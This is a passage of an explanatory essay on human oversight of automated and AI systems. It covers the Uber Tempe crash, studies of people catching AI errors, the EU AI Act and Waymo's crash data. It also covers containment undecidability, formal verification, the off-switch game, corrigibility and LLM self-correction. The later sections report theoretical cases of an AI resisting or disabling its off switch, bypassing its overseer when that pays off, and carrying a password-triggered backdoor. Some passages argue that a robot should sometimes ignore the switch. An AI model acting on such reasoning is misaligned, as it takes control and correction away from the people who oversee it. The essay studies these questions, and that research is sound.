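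The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Wiener's timing argument therefore does not rule out human supervision here, as long as the person is already watching the road. An operator relying on the alarm would have had only 0.2 seconds, which was far too little time.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for supervising operators poorly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent about a mostly reliable machine. Uber had originally put two people in each car. About five months before the crash it cut this to one, who also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber rarely checked the recordings from its cameras, yet it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

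After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Thirty-five years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this kind of job is so difficult. Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Automation also takes away the routine work that kept people ready for those tasks.

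Bainbridge described several ways in which this happens. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, but loses this skill without practice. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that knowledge. And because operators take over mainly when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual even though they have had little recent practice.

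Attention is a problem even for people who keep their skills. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can watch the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

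Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to a supervisor who never gets bored. If engineers use a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to judge which of its decisions are wrong. She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for driving, since almost anyone can see that a car should not hit a pedestrian. Her objection is more convincing when the right answer is not obvious, as with the chess table whose winning moves looked like mistakes to masters.

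The Tempe crash fits the part of her argument about attention better than the part about skill. The operator had driven for years and needed only to brake. She had also completed the route 73 times with the computer driving, so she had many chances to learn that it usually managed without her. But half an hour of boredom cannot fully explain her inattention, because she set up her phone before the trip began.

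Bainbridge's remedies included regular spells of manual control, practice on simulators, and computers that decide in a way and at a speed people can follow. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well. More alarms would not necessarily help, as the operators at Three Mile Island had found. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. By this standard, Uber should not have switched off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

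### Whether people catch an AI's mistakes

Many people who oversee AI have an easier job than Uber's operator, because they can consider each of the AI's answers before accepting it. Experiments on this kind of work measure how well people judge an AI's output when they are looking at it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If the results follow a normal distribution, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a demanding comparison,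 since a combination can do worse than the AI and still beat the unaided person. But the finding is discouraging for human supervision, because as AI systems improve, they will more often be better than the people working with them.

The usual explanation is *over-reliance*, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines partly as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The paper divides the remedies into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability, for example by giving explanations. Explanations were central to Michie's hopes for controllable machines, so it matters whether they help people find errors.

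Explanations of an AI's recommendations seem mostly to make people agree with it more. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams given explanations were no more accurate than teams shown only the AI's answer and its confidence.

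A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had more favourable results. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations therefore improved people's decisions overall, but there was no sign that they helped people recognise wrong advice.

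Suppose people behaved the same way with an AI that makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. Without explanations, they would correct 40 of the errors but reject 271 of the 900 correct answers, leaving 331 errors. With explanations, they would leave about 291. Either way, the supervised AI would make about three times as many errors as the AI alone. People would probably trust such an accurate AI more than the one in the experiment, so they would reject fewer correct answers, but they might also catch fewer errors.

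People may also use explanations less when the AI is wrong, which is when they need them most. In a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong.

A sensible design might send people only the cases about which the AI is least certain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 questions, of which the AI had got 76 wrong. Showing people output from the model, in a form called top-2 assistance, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. So the AI influenced its supervisors even on questions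 sent to them because the AI was unreliable.

Not all the results are bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies in which the best form of support depended on the task. In one task, people who saw explanations written by a language model recovered from the fewest AI errors, and those who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from the most, although the differences were not statistically significant. In another, people who saw explanations agreed with the AI most often when it was right and also recovered most often when it was wrong. An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs to test its own reviewers on the task they will do, counting the errors they catch separately from the correct answers they change to wrong ones.

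Even these experiments may overstate how well people supervise AI. Researchers have to include enough AI errors to measure how people respond, whereas someone overseeing a good system may go weeks without seeing one.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and assessing people's credit. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

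Uber's operator had most of the powers that Article 14 lists. She could override the system instantly, and her three weeks of training had covered its limits. (The article would not have applied directly to the car even in Europe, since most rules for vehicles are in separate laws.) Uber could have met much of the list on paper but would have had trouble showing that her oversight was effective.

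Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak protection against a lapse of attention, and Uber had already tried instructions and training. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Generally, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This should catch more errors, but it helps less if both people see the same misleading photograph.

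A legal duty to supervise can also put the blame on the wrong person. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a proposed framework for effective oversight, cites Elish's work. The term only partly fits the Tempe operator, since she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. It would fit an operator who was watching carefully but had only the program's late alarm as a warning.

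The requirement does not yet apply. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Taking the driver out

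If people are poor at monitoring a reliable machine, it may be safer to build one that needs no monitoring. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so its engineers cannot leave emergencies to an operator, as Uber's engineers did.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) has the latest peer-reviewed figures, which cover 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of people driving similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, caused serious injuries or set off an airbag. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists,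 and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has an interest in such results, but outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, found that over about 50 million miles Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

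Part of the difference might come from Waymo's newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Even compared with recent cars that had modern driver-assistance systems, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

Waymo's own more recent data covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected. This is still too little driving to say much about deaths, because only about three would be expected at the US rate of slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

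This is strong evidence that a driverless car can be safer than a human driver on suitable roads. It also shows that a good safety record doesn't require a supervisor. It does not show that removing the supervisor made Waymo's cars safer, because nobody compared the same cars with and without an attentive person on board. Driving is a favourable case because a car can usually stop when its software is uncertain, and its failure rate can be measured over millions of ordinary trips.

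People still have to decide where such cars may drive and when to take them off the road, which requires crash rates rather than quick reactions. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because Waymo's rivals had to report their crashes but not their mileage.

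## What can be proved about controlling a program

Waymo's crash record shows that its cars rarely injure people, but no number of safe miles can rule out a particular failure, as a mathematical proof sometimes can. But in the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer some questions about programs. That result alone does not show that nobody can guarantee control of a very capable AI, although some researchers have drawn that conclusion.

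### Why no checker can be right about every program

A program that counts to ten soon stops, or *halts*, while one that keeps adding one to a number runs forever. The *halting problem* is to find a single method that determines in a finite time whether any given program will halt on a given input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has run for a year may still halt the next day.

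Turing showed that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If a perfect halting checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. The program would then loop forever if the checker predicted that it would halt, and halt if the checker predicted an endless loop. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

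Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, used this result to show that no program can perfectly predict harm. They describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program *T* and an input *I* and does two things:

1. It runs *T* on *I*.
2. It harms people.

*T* only calculates, so the first step is harmless. The second step harms people, and HaltHarm reaches it exactly when *T* halts. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any *T* halts, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there can be no perfect harm checker.

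Rice's theorem extends this reasoning from harm to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file or whether it accepts exactly one password.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that no single checker can be right about every program, but any particular program may still be checkable. For example, most people could correctly judge a program that prints the date and stops. The proof also has little to do with intelligence, since HaltHarm is not intelligent.

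Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy stops it when it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Their theorem depends on the second condition, because a guard that blocks every program never lets a harmful one through. A more useful guard could approve the programs it can show to be safe and block the rest. The theorem means only that such a guard must block some harmless programs.

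One of their own examples is the *busy beaver*, a very simple program that writes the most symbols before halting of any program its size. No general method can identify busy beavers, but people can still settle the question for a particular size. In 2016, the record holder among programs with five working states was one that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs of that size remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof.

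Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Such an input would be a serious difficulty, but the language would not, because researchers have proved properties of many programs written in general-purpose languages. A checker also doesn't have to simulate everything a program might do, though Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it does. For example, if a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, a one-line proof shows that the result is always even, without running the program on any of the infinitely many inputs.

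### Accepting only programs that come with a proof

The most direct response is to require the developer to supply a proof with the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. A checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule, and it always finishes because a proof has a finite number of steps.

It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model can write a nonsensical proof without doing any damage, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. This is better than having one language model review another's work, since the two models may miss the same errors and the checker does not rely on either model's judgement.

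The drawback is that the checker also rejects safe programs that lack a proof. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes a company's files if it finds one. If no such number exists, the program is harmless, but the checker would reject it until somebody proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that there is no such number. Few companies need such a program. Developers usually have some reason to think their programs work, and can often rewrite a program to make that reason easier to prove. The practical difficulty has mostly been the labour involved. Anthropic gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

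### Machines that have to stop

Another reply is to build only machines that must halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network always halts. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has *L* bits, somebody could in principle run the network on all 2^*L* possible inputs and inspect every output.

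In practice, nobody could check every possible output in advance. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10^236 pictures. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output as the network produces it and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default, so the combined system can never produce an output that the judge rejects. The filter works like the simple monitors in fighter aircraft and shares their weakness, because somebody has to write a judge that recognises every bad output.

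Loops can remove the guarantee of halting. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and developers can make it stop after a set number of pieces. But an agent program may call the model again and again until it considers a task finished, which might never happen. Melo and colleagues propose counting the steps and forcing the whole agent to stop at a limit. They also propose making continued work less and less attractive by scoring it as

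reward − *αe*^(*βt*),

where *t* is the time the agent has been running. If the reward can't exceed 100, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1 per hour, the penalty outweighs any possible reward after about 46 hours.

A forced limit is safer than a penalty, because the penalty works only if the agent tries to maximise that score. Neither undoes anything the agent did before it stopped. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes it possible in principle to decide whether a system is aligned with human values, but does not make the system aligned. Their proposal removes the theoretical obstacle but does not solve the problem of the 10^236 pictures.

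### Proofs about the outside world

A program's effects depend on what it is connected to. The same command might turn on a lamp or open a dam, so a proof about harm needs a mathematical description of the world as well as of the program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof may establish only a bound, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. Developers would have to supply such a guarantee themselves for systems above a certain level of risk or capability.

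The bound holds only if the model is right. If a proof limits the chance of harm to *ε* when the model is adequate, and there is a chance *q* that it isn't, the overall chance of harm could be as high as

(1 − *q*)*ε* + *q*.

With *ε* at one in a million and *q* at 1%, this is just over 1%. Improving the proof until *ε* is one in a billion would make almost no difference, so the effort would be better spent on the model.

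Engineers have good models of falling aircraft and braking cars, but much worse models of what people will do with advice, and no agreed definition of harm. A specification can also leave something out, as the designers of the radar at Thule left out the moon. A program can then be proved to meet its specification and still fail.

### The proofs for 123 software libraries

Language models have recently made it much easier to prove properties of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to fix them before the property was true. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines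 of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.

OSS-Fuzz uses *fuzzing*, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs cover every input to such a test, up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that limit as 64 MB. The number of possible inputs within it has about 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

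| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | Any part of a library that those programs do not use |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failures of checks that programmers wrote into the code | Wrong answers that set off none of these |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Timing errors between parts that run at once |
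| Compiled code for RISC-V chips, in a model of the chip and of Linux | The same library compiled for other chips, and errors in the model |

An image library could therefore pass and still turn every picture upside down. The proofs also would not have covered the Remote Agent deadlock, because it involved two processes running at once. But the property they do cover is valuable, since attackers often break into computers through memory errors.

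To rely on the result, people need to trust the checker, the model of the computer and the statement that Claude proved, but they don't need to read the 180 million lines of proof. They also don't need to trust the compiler, the program that translates what programmers write into instructions for the chip, because the project proved properties of the compiled code.

x86, the processor design in most personal computers and servers, is much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a computer-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. This project also combined AI models with human experts.

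People still have to choose what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how the head of Anthropic's coding tool had Claude translate some of the company's own software into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but point out that it does not prove the software correct. A proof about a translation applies to the real program only if the translation is accurate, a problem that the people who checked Remote Agent's code with SPIN also faced. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but gains little confidence from hearing a system called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things.

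Claude wrote the library proofs, but none of them is about Claude's own behaviour. They show that people can safely use work from a system they cannot predict, as long as a simple program can check that kind of work.

### Whether a system can prove itself trustworthy

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it can express ordinary arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel constructed a statement *G* that is true exactly when the system *S* does not prove *G*. If *S* proved *G*, it could also verify that proof and so prove that *G* is false, which a consistent system can't do. So if *S* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true. This argument can be carried out inside *S*, so if *S* could also prove its own consistency, it would prove *G*,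 which is impossible. A program that reasons only with *S* thus cannot prove that *S* is consistent. A stronger system can, but the same question then arises about that system. This does not prevent a program from checking its own code for memory errors, testing its answers or finding its own mistakes, since none of these requires a proof that *S* is consistent. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

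### The off-switch game

Even a program with no errors might resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Having a goal that it can't achieve once it is off is enough to give it this reason, even without a survival instinct.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would do better not to disable its off switch. The robot is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

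Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

on average. If the robot waits, a perfectly informed person will allow the good act and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot gains by leaving its switch working because the person knows something it does not.

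Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. The limit becomes stricter as the robot grows more confident:

| Robot's probability that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
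|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. If the person sometimes chooses badly, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

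The robot should sometimes ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child turn it off. Adults also make mistakes. If people judged the 80% case only as well as those who saw explanations in the experiment on following and overriding AI advice, waiting for them would be worth about 3.5, less than the 4 from acting, so a robot that followed this theory would act without waiting for them.

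Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies will be less useful. The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there are other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

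Watching people may not resolve a robot's uncertainty about what they want. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that someone wants coffee, which is only in the kitchen, or a snack, which is in the kitchen and in a machine down the hall. If the person walks to the kitchen, the robot should raise the probability of coffee only to two thirds, since someone who wanted a snack would also go there half the time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the robot's confidence in one goal has a ceiling like this whenever every good action for that goal is also good for another. People can get around the ceiling by choosing actions that reveal more about their goal, if the robot knows they are doing so.

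### When the robot is wrong about its goal

The result also depends on the robot giving the true answer some probability. If it wrongly rules out that the act is harmful, it calculates that acting is worth 10 and waiting for an imperfect person is worth 10(1 − *e*), so it will act even though the person would have stopped it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a programming error that makes a robot ignore instructions. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. Only the person knows the risky option's value. In 10% of robots, the programmer has accidentally reversed a sign, so the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty robot always takes the risky option, whatever the person tells it. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The other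 95% of cases are worth at most +2 each and contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative however well the person instructs the robot.

An off switch does not help if the faulty robot can decide whether to obey it. The robot has no reason to obey, because it is certain that both possible outcomes of the risky option are good. Carey compares this robot with one that programmers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe option and switch the robot off if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9.

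Carey therefore argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the system, rather than on all its beliefs and values being right. This is convincing because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. But even a hard-coded switch works only if the robot can't avoid it. In another version of the game, the faulty robot takes a route that gives the person no chance to press the button.

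A robot rewarded for shutting down may shut down when it should be working. If designers instead set the reward equal to the expected reward for continuing, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the shutdown button can change the robot's decision.

### When the robot knows something the person does not

A robot can have a good reason to bypass people even when its goal is right and they reason perfectly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether it has obtained old or new deletion code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

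| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. The person refuses on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. Overall, always waiting is worth 1.

The assistant can do better by running old code immediately and asking the person only when it has new code. The person then knows that a request means new code, and agrees only on version 2.0. The average over the four combinations is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other arrangement has a higher average, and this one requires the assistant to bypass the person half the time.

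One remedy is for the assistant to tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it knows, it can always leave the decision to the person without losing anything. But if it can communicate only part of what it knows, the best arrangement may have it wait for the person less than if it could communicate nothing. Giving the person more information can also reduce waiting. The partial case is the realistic one, because an AI that has read a million documents cannot pass on everything relevant in a short request.

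In this game, the program benefits the person, on average, by bypassing them. Garber and colleagues show that the program that helps someone most may not always accept their control, so designers may have to give up some benefit to keep control.

### Ranking obedience above usefulness

Some researchers have tried to build acceptance of correction into the machine's goals, a property they call *corrigibility*. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals. He proves that the layer works in a large class of worlds without hostile forces, and his agents also have an incentive to protect important parts of it. Strong enough hostile forces may still break the layer.

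Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate scores and ranks them by weight. Suppose the task itself is worth between −10 and +10. These weights would satisfy his conditions:

| Score | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for permission | 43 |
| Switch access | Keeping the off switch working | 23 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | 22 |
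| Caution | Keeping future options open | 21 |
| Task | Being useful | 1 |

Acting without permission changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total score by 2 × 43 = 86. The assistant could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 on truthfulness, caution and the task combined. It therefore waits for permission, however confident it is and however badly the person makes decisions, which removes the main weakness of the off-switch game.

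The assistant isn't necessarily beneficial, though. Nayebi proves that a machine can accept correction and still do harm on average, or refuse correction and still do good on average. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the person will switch the assistant off whenever the available information favours doing so, which people who supervise AI often fail to do. The assistant also asks before every act, so it would be slow to use and would demand a lot of the person's attention.

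Real systems would have to learn the five scores from examples and would get them slightly wrong. For a single decision, Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation rises at most in proportion to the error. His theorem for longer tasks is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2*Mγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *M* is the largest total score in one step and *γ* is how much the assistant values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Under his conditions, the margin for caution is always smaller than caution's weight, while *M* is more than 4.5 times that weight, so the requirement can hold only if *γ* is below 0.1. An assistant with such a low *γ* barely plans ahead. Over ten steps, the theorem's limit on the chance of a violation then includes a factor of more than a billion, so it guarantees something only if the errors are extraordinarily small.

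Nayebi also considers an assistant that attackers have altered. By the halting argument, no program can decide for every such assistant whether it will ever break its rules. He therefore limits the check to a fixed number of steps and claims that a fast randomised test can then decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero. This claim is doubtful because attackers might have made the assistant misbehave only when it receives one particular 100-bit password. Testing every password would take about 40 trillion years, even at a billion a second. A proof could cover them all at once, as Claude's proofs covered every input under 64 MB, but such a proof would be far harder to find for a large neural network.

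## Language models that check their own answers

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will answer questions correctly, so developers often have the model check its own answers. It can check them against outside evidence, for example by testing a program it has written or sending a proof to a proof checker. It can also just reread an answer and decide whether to change it. In 2023, rereading usually made answers worse overall. Developers have since trained models to correct themselves much better, especially in mathematics.

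Rereading should help with some problems, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but it is easy to confirm with a pencil that 89 × 97 works. But a model rereads an answer using the same information it used to write it. If training has left it with the false information that a drug is safe for children, it will probably miss the mistake when it rereads. A failed test, by contrast, gives the model new information.

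### Why reviewing made answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. On a sample of 200 arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren, GPT-4 got 191 right at first, 183 after one review and 178 after a second. All four models they tested, on two or three sets of questions each, were less accurate after two reviews than before.

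When a model reviews its answers, it can correct wrong ones but also change right ones to wrong ones. The totals in the table below are GPT-4's, but the split between the two kinds of change is invented.

| | Right after two reviews | Wrong after two reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 176 | 15 | 191 |
| **Wrong at first** | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| **Total** | 178 | 22 | 200 |

In this example the model repairs 22% of its wrong answers and spoils 8% of its right ones, but ends up with 13 fewer right answers because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 had nine wrong answers and 191 right ones, so a review would have helped only if its repair rate was more than 21 times its spoiling rate. Even a review that repaired all nine wrong answers would have done net harm if it had spoiled ten right ones. A human supervisor who sometimes overrules a good program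 faces the same problem.

A high starting score is not the whole explanation, though. Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62% to 36.5% on the arithmetic problems, so it must have changed at least 41% of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suspected that being asked to review their answers pushed the models towards different ones. This was especially harmful on multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options often looked relevant. After one review, GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

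Earlier researchers had reported that self-correction worked, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. With that help, GPT-4's score on the arithmetic problems rose to 97.5%, because it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This method is not much use to someone who doesn't already know the answers, but it suggests why outside evidence is so valuable. A good software test can also be used to decide when a model should stop revising its work.

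Other reported gains from self-correction came from poor instructions in the original request. In a writing test with fixed requirements, a model given an earlier paper's instructions scored 53.0 at first and 61.1 after correcting itself. When Huang and colleagues made the original instructions clearer, the model's first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### Training a model to leave right answers alone

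In 2024 Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train models to avoid this fault, and described their method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that receive a high reward more likely. Here the model attempted each problem twice. A model can easily learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, so the researchers added a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

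Before this training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on its second attempt at a set of competition mathematics problems, changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of them and corrected a wrong answer on 4.6%, which lowered its score by 11.2 points. After the training, it changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% and corrected a wrong answer on 5.8%, which raised its score by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

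### Errors that models fix only in other people's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because nothing prompts it to use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. One model explained at length that 1 + 1 is 2 when a user wrote that it was 3, but when its own answer contained the same claim, it ended the answer without correcting it.

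Tsui defined a model's *blind spot* as

1 − (share correct when the error is in its own answer) / (share correct when the error is in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 15% of the time after the same error of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. The average was 64.5% for 14 openly available *non-reasoning* models, which answer without first writing out their reasoning at length. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot.

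Tsui traced the difference to the examples that developers train on. People who write sample answers for a model usually submit polished ones without false starts. In several common collections, the median example contained no words like "wait" or "however", while in one collection written by reasoning models the median was 170. Tsui then trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved at correcting mathematical errors even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it had apparently learned a general habit rather than new facts.

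A much simpler remedy was to add the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With its reasoning mode switched off, the Chinese model Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% correct to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on.

This result is striking, but every answer in that test contained an error, so reconsidering was always the right thing to do. The test therefore could not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Models did this in the 2023 experiments, so a developer should measure how often it happens before adding "Wait" routinely.

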